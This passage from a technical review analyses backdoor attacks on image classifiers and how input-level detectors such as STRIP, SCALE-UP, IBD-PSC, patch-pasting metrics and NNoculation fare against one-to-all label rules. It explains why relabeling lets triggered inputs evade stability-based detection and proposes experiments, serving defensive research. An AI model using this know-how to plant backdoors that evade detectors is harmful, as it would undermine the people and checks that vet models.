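| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

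Under the one-to-all rule, the entropy is the same at both ends and at least as high in between. This holds for any starting probabilities, because the entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, and here both parts have the same entropy. Mixing can raise the entropy by at most one bit, the uncertainty about which of the two parts applies.

Reducing the damage that blending does to a one-to-all trigger would therefore not let STRIP detect the attack. A sturdier trigger or a gentler blend would lower the entropy only to the level of a clean input, raising the AUROC from below 0.5 to about 0.5 at best. Under an all-to-one rule, the same improvement takes the entropy to zero, and STRIP starts to work.

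The all-to-one results may also explain why STRIP scored below 0.5 against the traffic-sign warp and the filter. A trigger that acts at half strength makes an input look cleaner than a clean one, even when the attack has only one target label. The warp's score of 0.510 on CIFAR-10 would fit a trigger that fails almost completely in most blends.

This is all a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured λ. It also assumes that a weakened trigger simply averages two predictions, which may be wrong because a network adds up evidence for each class before converting it to probabilities. If the network averages the evidence instead, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 still rises from 0.52 to 1.13 bits at half strength. But a prediction split almost evenly between two neighboring classes, such as 3 and 4, can become more certain. The trigger moves class 3's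 support to class 4, so class 4 has strong support both with and without the trigger.

Partial survival of the trigger raises STRIP's published score only if it occurs within single blends. If the trigger works fully in half of the blends and not at all in the others, the average entropy stays the same. A version of STRIP that pools the predictions before computing entropy would show an increase in that case too.

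Simpler explanations are possible. The model may be less confident when a one-to-all trigger is present because that backdoor is harder to learn. A warp or filter may also make the object harder to recognize, which would raise the entropy whether or not the trigger works.

Fu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight than the AUROC to the inputs ranked most suspicious. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are really poisoned. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, guessing gives an area of about 0.5. For the 14 single-label attacks, this area was within about 0.02 of the AUROC, but for the one-to-all attack it was 0.601 against an AUROC of 0.457.

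Both values could arise if a minority of poisoned digits had lower entropies than nearly all clean ones, while most of the other poisoned digits had higher entropies. Neither simple explanation predicts this pattern. Tied scores can also inflate the area under the curve, depending on how the software connects the curve's points, so this area may not mean much.

Veldanda and colleagues' result suggests the opposite. At a nominal false rejection rate of 5%, STRIP caught only 1.61% of the poisoned digits, so they were rare among the inputs with the lowest entropies. But the difference between 1.61% and 5% could come from the threshold. If Veldanda's team calculated it from a normal distribution, which fits MNIST entropies poorly, STRIP may have flagged far fewer than 5% of the clean digits. The AUROC doesn't have this problem because it uses no threshold.

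### Several labels and several triggers

Experiments with one trigger for each label show that the number of labels does not explain STRIP's weakness, although several descriptions of the weakness refer to that number.

Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers and ten target labels, and STRIP caught almost every poisoned input. They also trained a network in which the same ten triggers all led to one class. Every trigger succeeded on 100% of pictures in both networks, and clean accuracy was similar, at 87.17% with ten labels and 86.12% with one. STRIP separated clean and poisoned pictures without error on the one-label network.

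The table compares these results with those of Veldanda and colleagues. Gao and colleagues fixed the false rejection rate at 0.5% for the ten-label network and reported no errors of either kind for the other network. Veldanda and colleagues used a rate of 5% throughout.

| Backdoor | Triggers | Labels | Does the label depend on the picture? | Poisoned inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues | 10 | 1 | No | 0% |
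| CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues | 10 | 10 | No | at most 0.1% |
| Faces, Veldanda and colleagues | 3 | 1 | No | 4.9% to 53.7% |
| Faces, Veldanda and colleagues | 3 | 3 | No | 3% to 44.3% |
| MNIST, Veldanda and colleagues | 1 | 10 | Yes | 98.39% |

Adding labels hardly changed the results as long as each trigger had its own label. The damage explanation is consistent with this, because the triggers stayed the same. But it doesn't account for why a network with ten labels was easy to check in one case and almost impossible in another, unless the MNIST trigger happened to be very fragile. The relabeling explanation predicts this difference from the label rules alone.

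Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10 with another detector, IBD-PSC, which changes the model's weights instead of blending pictures. They compared backdoors that have a single trigger and several labels with backdoors whose labels depend on the strength of a patch. After the defense, a single-trigger attack with ten labels still succeeded on 72.5% of pictures, while the attacks that used different patches for different labels stayed below 40% for every number of labels tested. This shows that dependence on the picture matters more than the number of labels for at least one other detector, but it isn't evidence about blending.

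An attack with many target labels can still evade STRIP if blending destroys its triggers. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) trains a network to produce a faint perturbation for any image and any label the attacker chooses. Each perturbation points only to the chosen label. If it survived blending, every blend should get that label, so relabeling couldn't hide this attack from STRIP. Running STRIP on the attack and counting how often the perturbation survives blending would show how well damage to the trigger alone can hide an attack.

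### Backdoors that work on only some classes

Attacks that have a single target label but whose effect depends on the picture test the other half of the argument. Gao and colleagues' trigger, designed to make a classifier label pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse", worked on 98.20% of pictures from those classes. It also worked on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which it was not meant to affect.

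Although the entropies of clean and poisoned inputs differed visibly, Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender could not set a usable threshold from clean images alone. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because they don't report a false acceptance rate for their usual threshold, which requires only clean images.

Gao and colleagues used a trigger that STRIP had never missed when it sent every class to the same label, and they kept the data set and network type the same. Changing which classes the trigger affects was enough to make detection harder. The trigger was no fainter than before, but damage from blending is still a possible explanation, because a network that must also check the class may respond to the trigger less strongly.

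*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware detection, found a larger difference. It tested STRIP against a universal backdoor, which works on any malicious program, and a selective one, which is meant to work only on a chosen family of malware. The researchers used Gao and colleagues' code, after first checking it on CIFAR-10. On 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned samples, STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.801 against the universal backdoor and less than 0.486 against the selective one.

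At a false rejection rate of 15%, STRIP missed at least 88.3% of selective attacks for each of the three families tested, whereas flagging 15% of all samples at random would miss 85%. STRIP also did poorly against the universal backdoor, missing 97% of those attacks at a false rejection rate of 3%, despite the AUROC of 0.801. The researchers suggest that the sparse yes-or-no features of the malware data may explain these results. Mixing two lists of such features is very different from overlaying two photographs, so these figures are weak evidence about images.

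### A one-to-all attack with an almost invisible trigger

Fu and colleagues tested every combination in the two-by-two table except a one-to-all rule with a fragile trigger. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues tested this combination on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB using LIRA, an attack that computes a faint disturbance for each picture. They plotted the entropies of clean and poisoned inputs and concluded that the attack was very hard for STRIP to detect.

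The disturbance was limited to 0.005. If that is a fraction of full brightness, it changes a pixel by little more than one level out of 255, and an equal-weight blend halves the change. Both explanations therefore predict that detection will fail, so the result doesn't support one over the other.

The plots also show that the team used a different score from the published one. The entropies for GTSRB lie on a scale from 10 to 16, but 43 classes allow at most 5.43 bits if the probabilities add up to 1. A sum over several blends or a different way of converting the network's outputs could explain the larger values. Neither would affect the relabeling explanation, which applies to any score that ignores which label is which. But the entropies can't be compared with those that Gao and colleagues measured, and without an AUROC or error rates it is hard to tell whether LIRA did better or worse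 than a simple pixel pattern.

WaNet also has a one-to-all version, which might have provided a second case, but the STRIP results discussed here cover only WaNet backdoors with a single target label. Veldanda and colleagues confirmed that STRIP fails against these on MNIST and GTSRB. This again shows that a fragile trigger can defeat STRIP, but not what the one-to-all label rule adds.

### The missing experiment

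A decisive test would change only the label rule and measure directly whether the trigger survives. Each existing study has part of this design. Wang and colleagues kept the trigger, data and network fixed while varying the number of labels, but didn't run STRIP. Riaz and Yu ran STRIP on networks that had the same trigger and label but differed in how often the trigger worked. They tested only single-label attacks.

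The experiment could start on MNIST, where training is cheap. The digit network that Gao and colleagues used has only about 81,000 weights.

1. Choose one trigger, such as a small square in a dark corner, and put it on a fixed set of training images.
2. Train one group of networks with the label 0 on all of these images, and another group with the next digit up. Leave everything else the same, including the random starting weights.
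3. Blend each test digit with the same clean images twice, once without the trigger and once with it.
4. Record the model's full list of probabilities for every blend, then calculate STRIP's score from them.
5. Repeat with several blend weights, since Gao and colleagues didn't state theirs.

The pairs of blends in step 3 let us measure whether the trigger survives blending. Suppose the model labels a blend as 5 without the trigger. The trigger has survived if the model labels the same blend with the trigger as 6 under the one-to-all rule, or as 0 under the constant rule. We can't use the unblended digit's label for this comparison, because blending can change the label even when the trigger works.

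A researcher who planted the backdoor can add the trigger again after blending, which a defender can't do. The clean image then can't dim or cover the trigger, so every poisoned blend carries it at full strength. The two explanations predict very different results for this test if each is treated as the whole cause.

| Test | If relabeling is the cause | If damage is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One label, trigger added again after blending | AUROC near 1 | AUROC near 1 |
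| One-to-all, trigger added again after blending | AUROC about 0.5 | AUROC near 1 |

The single-label networks serve as a check. If STRIP fails on them even with a fresh trigger in each blend, the networks don't respond to the trigger in blended pictures, and the test provides no evidence about the label rule.

Each rule would need several networks, because a single pair could give a misleading answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated their IBD-PSC test five times with five labels, the attack success rate after the defense averaged 43.0%, with a standard deviation of 35.6 percentage points. The two groups will also differ in attack success, because the one-to-all rule is harder to learn. Calculating the AUROC again using only digits on which the trigger works before blending would remove that difference.

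The recorded probabilities would also test whether a trigger that partly survives blending raises the entropy. If it does, the extra probability should appear on the label that the attack's rule assigns to the recognized class, so a blend recognized as a 5 would have its probability split between 5 and 6. If the model is merely less confident, the extra probability should spread over other digits as well. If the AUROC stays below 0.5 when the trigger is added again after blending, damage to the trigger can't be the reason for the low AUROC.

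## Whether other stability tests fail in the same way

STRIP flags a picture if its prediction stays the same when it is blended with other pictures. Two later detectors look for the same stability without blending. SCALE-UP brightens the test picture, and IBD-PSC alters the network instead. If STRIP fails against one-to-all attacks only because blending damages the trigger, these two detectors should do better.

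### SCALE-UP brightens the picture

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for a defender who sees only the model's labels, not its probabilities. It multiplies every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn and asks the model to classify each result. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and anything above 1 is cut back to 1. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the label of the original picture:

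SPC(x) = (number of factors n with C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of factors)

Here C(x) is the label of picture x, and SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. If four of the five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of a trigger. The defender needs no clean images, although a few from each class help correct for classes whose clean pictures are naturally stable.

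SCALE-UP builds on an earlier finding that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the method brightens the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.918 against the warping attack WaNet and 0.945 against an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture. STRIP scored 0.475 and 0.498 on the same attacks. When Guo and colleagues added random noise instead of brightening the pictures, their detector fell to 0.497 and 0.421.

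These attacks all had a single target label, so the kind of perturbation matters a lot when the trigger is fragile. A detector can avoid some of STRIP's failures by perturbing the image differently. The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Hou and colleagues measured only 0.672 for SCALE-UP against WaNet on CIFAR-10.

Brightening an image can also hide a trigger. Hou and colleagues point out that a white square stays white while its surroundings turn white too. Multiplying pixel values by 11 turns every pixel above about 23, on the scale from 0 to 255, white, so the square stands out only against a nearly black background.

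Guo and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a simplified classifier, which scores each label by adding up the training images with that label, weighted by their similarity to the test picture. If there are about as many poisoned training images as clean ones, a brightened picture with the trigger always gets the target label. This is because the poisoned images share its trigger, so they outweigh the clean images, and they all have the target label. Under a one-to-all rule, the poisoned images would have ten different labels, and the predicted label would depend on what the rest of the picture resembles. The theorem also leaves out the capping of pixel values at full brightness, which hides a white square.

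### IBD-PSC amplifies the network

Pixel values have an upper limit, but a network's weights don't. IBD-PSC, the detector of Hou and colleagues, therefore changes the batch normalization layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer standardizes each signal a that passes through it, using the signal's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then rescales it with two learned numbers, γ and β:

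b = γ·(a − μ)/σ + β

The detector multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in some of these layers:

1. Starting from the last layer, amplify one more layer at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five copies of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Classify the test picture with the original network and note the label.
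4. Average the probabilities that the five copies give to this label, and flag the picture if the average exceeds 0.9.

IBD-PSC had AUROCs between 0.972 and 1 against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including 0.984 against WaNet. All seven attacks targeted class 0. Hou and colleagues also tested each of the ten classes as the target, with little effect on detection, but each network still had only one target.

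Single-target attacks can also evade detection. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that poisons at most 0.01% of the training data and uses a trigger that moves images toward the boundaries between classes. IBD-PSC typically caught less than 10% of the poisoned inputs. SCALE-UP caught more, which Feng and colleagues attribute largely to its aggressive design.

Hou and colleagues explain their method with a model in which the network's internal features form one cloud of points for each class. They derive that a backdoor's target class has the widest cloud. Amplification pushes every picture's features outward, and a point far from the center most likely belongs to the widest cloud. Clean pictures therefore drift to the target label, which poisoned pictures already have and keep.

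Under the usual one-to-all rule, no class has this special role, because each class receives the poisoned pictures of only one other class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), which examines networks instead of inputs, notes that such attacks leave anomalies in the final-layer parameters of every class. Even if amplification pushed all CIFAR-10 pictures toward "truck", only pictures that the original network already labeled as trucks would look stable. These are the clean trucks and the ships with a trigger, which make up a tenth of the clean pictures and a tenth of the triggered pictures, so the detector could not tell clean pictures from triggered ones.

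Real networks follow this model only loosely. It implies that clean pictures of the target class also keep their label and set off false alarms. For a simple patch trigger, however, IBD-PSC flagged only 0.2% of these pictures, because the amplified copies tended to reclassify them as a harder class such as "cat". For WaNet, it flagged 69.2%.

SCALE-UP has this problem even with the patch. Hou and colleagues found that it flagged 72.7% of clean pictures from the target class and 29.0% of other clean pictures. A one-to-all attack makes every class a target, so it could cause more false alarms across the whole data set, though they did not test this.

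### The label rule hides the difference from both tests

The argument that renaming labels leaves STRIP's entropy unchanged carries over to these detectors. Let C(x) be the class that the network recognizes in a clean picture, and C′(x) the class that it recognizes after the picture has been brightened or the network amplified. If the backdoor stays fully active, the same picture with the trigger gets the label η(C(x)) before the change and η(C′(x)) after it. A one-to-all rule η never gives two classes the same label, so

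η(C′(x)) = η(C(x)) exactly when C′(x) = C(x)

The picture with the trigger therefore keeps its label exactly when the clean picture does, so SCALE-UP gives both the same score. IBD-PSC does too, because the probability it measures has the same value, just for a different label. As with blends, this assumes that the backdoor acts on the altered picture or network as it does on the original. If the trigger stops working, the label usually reverts to the benign class, which also counts as a change and makes the picture with the trigger look even less suspicious.

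When several classes share a label, some recognition errors don't change the output. For the next table, we assume ten classes in equal groups and a perturbed network that recognizes 40% of pictures correctly, which is roughly the point at which IBD-PSC stops adding layers to its first copy. We also assume that the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| Attacker-chosen labels | Errors that leave the label unchanged | Poisoned pictures that keep their label | Clean pictures that keep their label |
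|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 9 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 1 of 9 | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 0 of 9 | 40% | 40% |

A stability test should therefore lose its signal gradually as the number of labels grows. With two labels the groups still differ clearly, and with five they differ very little.

The attacker gets this protection just by changing the labels, which is more convenient than training specifically against these detectors. Guo and colleagues trained a network to give brightened poisoned pictures their true labels. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but a little random noise then disabled the trigger. Hou and colleagues trained backdoored networks to keep classifying clean pictures correctly under amplification. IBD-PSC's AUROC did not fall below 0.819 in this test, because the detector amplified more layers to compensate.

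### Six defenses against one to ten labels

Wang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and four other defenses against attacks with several labels. These were the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, which used a white square as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the training images.

Two of the other defenses, Anti-Backdoor Learning and The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B), assume that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. The other two are Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that can be reached with an unusually small trigger, and Fine-Pruning. The table shows the attack success rate (in percent) after each defense, given as the mean over five runs followed by the standard deviation.

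| Labels | No defense | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Anti-Backdoor Learning | V&B | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 12.1 ± 10.2 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 6.0 ± 9.2 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 5.9 ± 8.6 | 46.6 ± 12.0 | 86.0 ± 4.1 | 4.6 ± 5.7 | 90.3 ± 0.6 | 79.3 ± 17.6 |
| 5 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 43.0 ± 35.6 | 53.9 ± 12.0 | 78.4 ± 5.3 | 58.9 ± 13.2 | 86.0 ± 2.2 | 71.5 ± 18.5 |
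| 8 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 51.6 ± 34.0 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 87.8 ± 0.5 | 47.1 ± 40.4 |
| 10 | 86.7 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 9.1 | 73.3 ± 4.6 | 79.0 ± 3.7 | 85.4 ± 1.5 | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 10.1 |

Every defense worked reasonably well against a single label. With ten labels, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP reduced the attack's success rate by only about 14 percentage points. Both did worse with each increase in the number of labels, as the derivation predicts. The white square may have put SCALE-UP at a disadvantage, since brightening can hide it, but the square was the same in every row, so it can't explain why the remaining success rate rose from 12.1% to 73.3%.

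The two detectors' figures measure the attack success that remains after unlearning, not detection rates. Neither detector removes a backdoor, so Wang and colleagues used each one to pick out 1% of the training images and then applied unlearning, which trains the network further to push it away from those images' labels. The figures therefore depend on both the detection and the unlearning.

One percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, and 2,500 were poisoned, so a perfect detector selecting 1% would pass only poisoned images to the unlearning step. In a single-label attack, all 500 would show the same association between trigger and label, while in a one-to-all attack they would be split among ten associations, with about 50 examples of each. Unlearning might therefore do worse against a one-to-all attack even if the detector made no mistakes. Giving the unlearning step 500 images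 known to be poisoned would show how much of the loss in performance comes from detection, but the study doesn't include this control.

Choosing only 500 images also makes the detector's task easier in one way, because it only has to be right about the most suspicious images. This may be why IBD-PSC still did well with two labels. SCALE-UP's score has only six possible values with five factors, so many clean and poisoned images may tie for the highest score. That could explain why it did worse than IBD-PSC with one and two labels.

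Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with fewer poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the ten-label attack succeeded on only 43.8% of pictures without any defense. It still succeeded on 35.0% after IBD-PSC and 37.9% after SCALE-UP. These last two figures are lower than those at 5%, but the attack was also weaker before either defense was applied. Only 100 training images were poisoned at this rate, so at least 400 of the 500 images chosen for unlearning were clean.

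Fine-Pruning is an exception at the 5% poisoning rate, where it reduced the ten-label attack's success rate to 5.8%. This seems to conflict with the explanation that pruning fails because a backdoor with several labels uses the same class recognition as the clean task. The result may depend on the settings, because the same method left a success rate of 44.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.6%.

An experiment in an appendix gives more direct evidence about stability because it involves no unlearning. Wang and colleagues amplified a growing number of batch normalization layers and measured the share of poisoned images that still got the attacker-chosen label. That share stayed stable when there was a single such label but fell rapidly when there were two or more. Blending can cover or dim the trigger, but amplification leaves the image unchanged, so a stability test can fail even when the trigger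 is intact.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks overfit less to the trigger when there are more labels. But if the relabeling argument is right, the same fall would occur with ten labels even if the network responded to the trigger at full strength, because amplification impairs the network's ability to recognize the class. The wrong labels would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the amplified network mistakes a cat for a dog. The shift rule turns "dog" into "frog", so the output is "frog" if the trigger still works and "dog" if it doesn't. The published curves can't be used for this check because they show only how often the label was right.

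### Many labels with a separate trigger for each

Like STRIP, IBD-PSC works better against attacks with many target labels when each label has its own trigger. In the One-to-N attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, patches of different brightness led to different labels, and the attacks' success rate after the defense always stayed below 40%. The network can still overfit to each patch, and the label doesn't depend on whether the network recognizes the object.

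The comparison also weakens the objection about unlearning, because with ten labels both attacks required the network to unlearn ten associations. It doesn't eliminate the objection, since a link between a patch and a label may be easier to unlearn than a rule that depends on the object.

The difference is convincing only for the larger numbers of labels. With five labels, the single-trigger attack averaged 43.0% with a standard deviation of 35.6 points, which is hardly distinguishable from a value below 40%. A remaining success rate of up to 40% is also much higher than the 0.6% for a single label, so extra labels may cause some difficulty even when each has its own trigger. SCALE-UP was not part of this comparison, and it might do badly against such an attack because brightening changes the property that determines the label.

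### Better results for SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC

Guo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the failure of SCALE-UP. They planted backdoors on CIFAR-10 with a growing number of "infected" labels, using 4×4-pixel patches. Detection worsened slightly as the number grew, but the AUROC was still at least 0.883 when all ten labels were infected.

The paper that reported an AUROC of 0.883 doesn't state whether a single trigger led to all ten labels or each label had its own. With separate triggers, the result wouldn't conflict with the derivation, because the label wouldn't depend on the object in the picture. With a single trigger and a one-to-all rule, 0.883 would be strong evidence against the derivation, which predicts about 0.5. The two studies also measured different things. AUROC describes how well the detector ranks test pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how much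 of the attack remained after unlearning, so a detector could rank pictures fairly well and still leave a poor final result.

Attacks that work only on images of a certain class are another test, because they have a single target but their effect still depends on the benign class. Against such an attack on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.971 for SCALE-UP and 0.617 for STRIP. Against the class-specific attack developed by Tang and colleagues, however, Hou and colleagues measured 0.614 for SCALE-UP, 0.431 for STRIP and 0.986 for IBD-PSC.

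The training data may explain the discrepancy for SCALE-UP. Tang and colleagues' attack relies on cover images to stop the trigger from working on other classes, but Guo and colleagues mention none. Without them, a trigger learned on one class tends to work on others too, so the attack behaves more like an all-to-one attack. However, STRIP's score fell from 0.989 against Guo and colleagues' ordinary patch attack to 0.617, which suggests that the class did matter to some extent.

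The 0.986 for IBD-PSC is harder to reconcile with the derivation. If amplification made the network mistake a picture for one of another class, the trigger should no longer apply and the label should change. Hou and colleagues' model could explain the result, since this attack still has one target class toward which amplified pictures can drift. A one-to-all attack combines dependence on the benign class with several labels. The first alone is therefore not enough to defeat IBD-PSC, and the One-to-N results suggest that the second alone isn't enough either.

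## Detectors that can still catch one-to-all inputs

A one-to-all rule can defeat STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC because it applies the same relabeling to every prediction they compare. It no longer hides the attack when a detector compares a prediction that the trigger affects with one that it doesn't, since a 3 is labeled 4 with the trigger and 3 without it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can make this comparison by cutting pictures apart or retraining the network. The network's inner layers may also show what it recognized before it changed the label.

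### Pasting instead of blending

Fu and colleagues' detector needs only the network's labels and 30 clean images. It pastes a rectangle from the center of the test image into the same place in each clean image, and pastes the center of each clean image into the test image. Pasting replaces pixels rather than averaging them, so each trigger pixel either keeps its full contrast or disappears.

Here, z is the test image, xᵢ is a clean image, f is the suspect network, and U is the rectangle cut out of an image. Each of the five metrics is the fraction of the clean images, or of the noise samples, for which two labels agree.

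| Metric | Labels that must agree | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, r | f(paste(U_z, xᵢ)) = f(z) | Clean images that take on the test image's label |
| Weakness, w | f(paste(U_z, xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ) | Clean images that keep their own label |
| Sensitivity, s | f(paste(U_xᵢ, z)) = f(z) | Cases where the test image keeps its label |
| Inverse sensitivity, is | f(paste(U_xᵢ, z)) = f(xᵢ) | Cases where the test image takes on the clean image's label |
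| Noise invariance, Inv | f(z + εᵢ) = f(z) | Noisy copies of the test image that keep its label |

For example, if the rectangle from z changes the labels of 12 of the 30 clean images to z's label, r is 0.4. Fu and colleagues repeat the pasting with 16 rectangles, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and add noise at 16 strengths, so each metric gives a list of 16 numbers.

The next step is novelty detection, which learns what clean images look like and flags whatever differs from them. For each metric, the standard Local Outlier Factor algorithm learns the lists of the 30 clean images and scores how well a new list fits among them. A sixth copy of the algorithm combines the five scores. As in STRIP, the threshold has the form μ − hσ, with μ and σ calculated here from the clean images' combined scores. Fu and colleagues use another 100 clean images to find a value of h that gives an acceptable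 false-alarm rate.

None of this requires a poisoned image, but it does require many predictions for each test image. With 16 rectangles, two directions of pasting and 30 clean images, the network classifies 960 pasted images. The noise adds 480 more, for a total of 1,440 predictions, compared with 100 in the main STRIP experiments.

### The result on one-to-all inputs

On the MNIST network with the one-to-all backdoor, the detector had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.457 for STRIP. At the chosen threshold, it caught every poisoned digit and flagged 7.6% of the clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 95.17% to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 97.24% to 90.7% because a flagged digit no longer counts as correctly classified.

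Only two of the 15 backdoors in the study had more false alarms than this. Some of the alarms were useful, though, because they were for clean digits that the network had misread. The figures imply that the detector rejected about 38% of these digits, but only 6.7% of the clean digits that the network read correctly. The detector also lowered accuracy on an MNIST network without a backdoor, from 98.95% to 95.86%.

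A stricter threshold may not help much. Any detector that catches everything at a false positive rate of 7.6% has an AUROC of at least 0.924. This detector's AUROC is only 0.014 higher, which would mean that it catches about 18% of poisoned digits on average at false positive rates below 7.6%. But the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.974, which is too high for a detector that catches so few at those rates, so these figures may not all come from the same set of scores.

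### Why large rectangles expose the attack

Fu and colleagues noticed that small rectangles gave similar values of *r* and *is* for clean and one-to-all inputs, while large rectangles separated the two groups. This may be because a one-to-all backdoor needs both the trigger and the digit to produce its label and a large rectangle contains both.

That guess is wrong. If a rectangle from a poisoned 3 carries both the digit and the trigger into a clean 7, the network outputs 4, the same label it gives the poisoned 3, so r is high. If the rectangle comes from a clean 3, the network outputs 3, which also matches, so r is equally high. The trigger moves with the digit, so the label rule hides it here just as it does from STRIP.

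The table covers every case under three assumptions: the network behaves like a digit classifier with an optional label shift, it bases its label on whichever digit fills most of the picture, and the clean images are spread evenly over the ten digits. Each cell gives the value for a clean input, then for a poisoned one.

| The rectangle covers | r | w | s | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither digit nor trigger | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
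| The digit only | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| The trigger only | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1 |

Only a rectangle that separates the digit from the trigger exposes the attack. If the trigger sits in a corner, as in the original attack by Gu and colleagues, a large central rectangle covers the digit but not the trigger. Pasting the center of a poisoned 3, which has the label 4, onto a clean image makes that image look like an ordinary 3. When the center of a clean 7 is pasted onto an image with the trigger in its corner, the network classifies the result as an 8. So *r* and *is* should differ for large rectangles, and *w* and *s* should not. Fu and colleagues observed this difference between *r* and *is*.

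Another of their experiments supports this account. They added rectangles that start from the bottom right corner. A small one would cover a corner trigger but not the digit, a case where the table predicts a difference in w. With the extra rectangles, the detector based on w alone reached an AUROC of 0.972, and the full detector's AUROC rose from 0.938 to 0.972.

Fu and colleagues say that their method works where STRIP fails because using several regions avoids breaking the trigger. The metrics w and is do depend on an intact trigger, because it has to work in a new picture. But r exposes the attack because the trigger is missing from the pasted region. The detector's success therefore doesn't show that damage from blending caused STRIP's failure. The improvement could come from pasting, which preserves the trigger, or from comparing labels with and without the trigger.

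One could separate the two by pasting the centers of clean digits into the test image and scoring the results with STRIP's entropy. A corner trigger would stay intact in every copy, as in the proposed test that adds the trigger again after blending, and the same predictions apply.

MNIST suits this detector because the digits sit in the middle and leave the corners empty. A warp or a color filter has no location, so no rectangle can separate it from the object, and detection then depends heavily on the noise metric. In Fu and colleagues' results for warps with a single target label, adding that metric raised the AUROC from 0.508 to 0.924 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.746 to 0.992 on traffic signs. Against a one-to-all warp, the metric would help only if noise disabled the warp before it made the object unrecognizable, so that the label reverted to the benign class. If the object became unrecognizable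 first, clean and poisoned inputs would change labels equally often. Fu and colleagues didn't test this case, but they expect a successful evasion to use a trigger that has no fixed region and tolerates noise about as well as benign features do.

### Comparing the network with a retrained copy

Veldanda and colleagues' defense, NNoculation, compares two networks instead of two pictures. The defender retrains copies of the suspect network on clean images and on noisy versions of them, in which random values replace 10% to 60% of the pixels. The defender uses a high learning rate, which makes each training step move the weights further, to push the copies away from what the attacker trained the network to do. Among the copies that lose no more than three percentage points of accuracy on the defender's own clean images, the defender keeps the one trained with the highest learning rate and, if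 several remain, the most noise.

The original network and the copy then both classify each incoming image, and the system quarantines the image if they disagree. For a poisoned input of class y, the original network gives the attacker-chosen label η(y), and a copy that has lost the backdoor gives y. These differ whenever the attack changes the label, so the number of labels the attacker uses doesn't matter.

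On the MNIST network with a one-to-all backdoor, retraining reduced the attack success rate from 95.91% to zero and clean accuracy from 97.76% to 95.3%. The original network and the retrained copy must therefore have disagreed on every poisoned digit on which the attack worked. Veldanda and colleagues don't report how many clean digits the system quarantined, but based on the two accuracies, the share must be between about 2.5% and 6.9%. A false alarm does less harm here than with the five metrics, because the system still answers with the copy's label, which is usually right.

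Once the quarantine holds 200 images, the defender can use them to train a CycleGAN to add the trigger to clean images. A CycleGAN is a type of network that learns to convert pictures from one collection into the style of another. The defender knows the true labels of the clean images and trains both classifiers to give those labels even when the trigger is present. On MNIST, where the attack success rate was already zero, this raised clean accuracy to 96.21%.

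This second round of training depends on what share of incoming images is poisoned. Veldanda and colleagues assumed a share of 20%, but found that the attack success rate on a face recognition network fell almost to zero once the share exceeded 4%. If only 1% of images carry the trigger and the networks disagree on 5% of clean ones, about five in six quarantined images will be clean, and the CycleGAN will have few poisoned images to learn from.

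An attacker who expects NNoculation can add noise to the training data in advance. This can't easily save the backdoor, but it can make the defense reduce clean accuracy more. In a test on the MNIST attack, the retrained copy again lost nearly all of the backdoor, leaving a success rate of 1.3%, but its clean accuracy fell from 96.74% to 87.38%. Further training on the quarantined images raised clean accuracy to 93.22%.

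NNoculation also needs more from the defender than the five metrics do. It requires access to the weights, and in the MNIST experiment it used 4,500 clean images. When Veldanda and colleagues cut the clean data for a face recognition network to about two images per person, the attack still succeeded on 33.71% of inputs after both rounds of training. The first round takes tens of minutes and the CycleGAN takes about five hours, but the network can stay in use in the meantime.

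### Following an image through the layers

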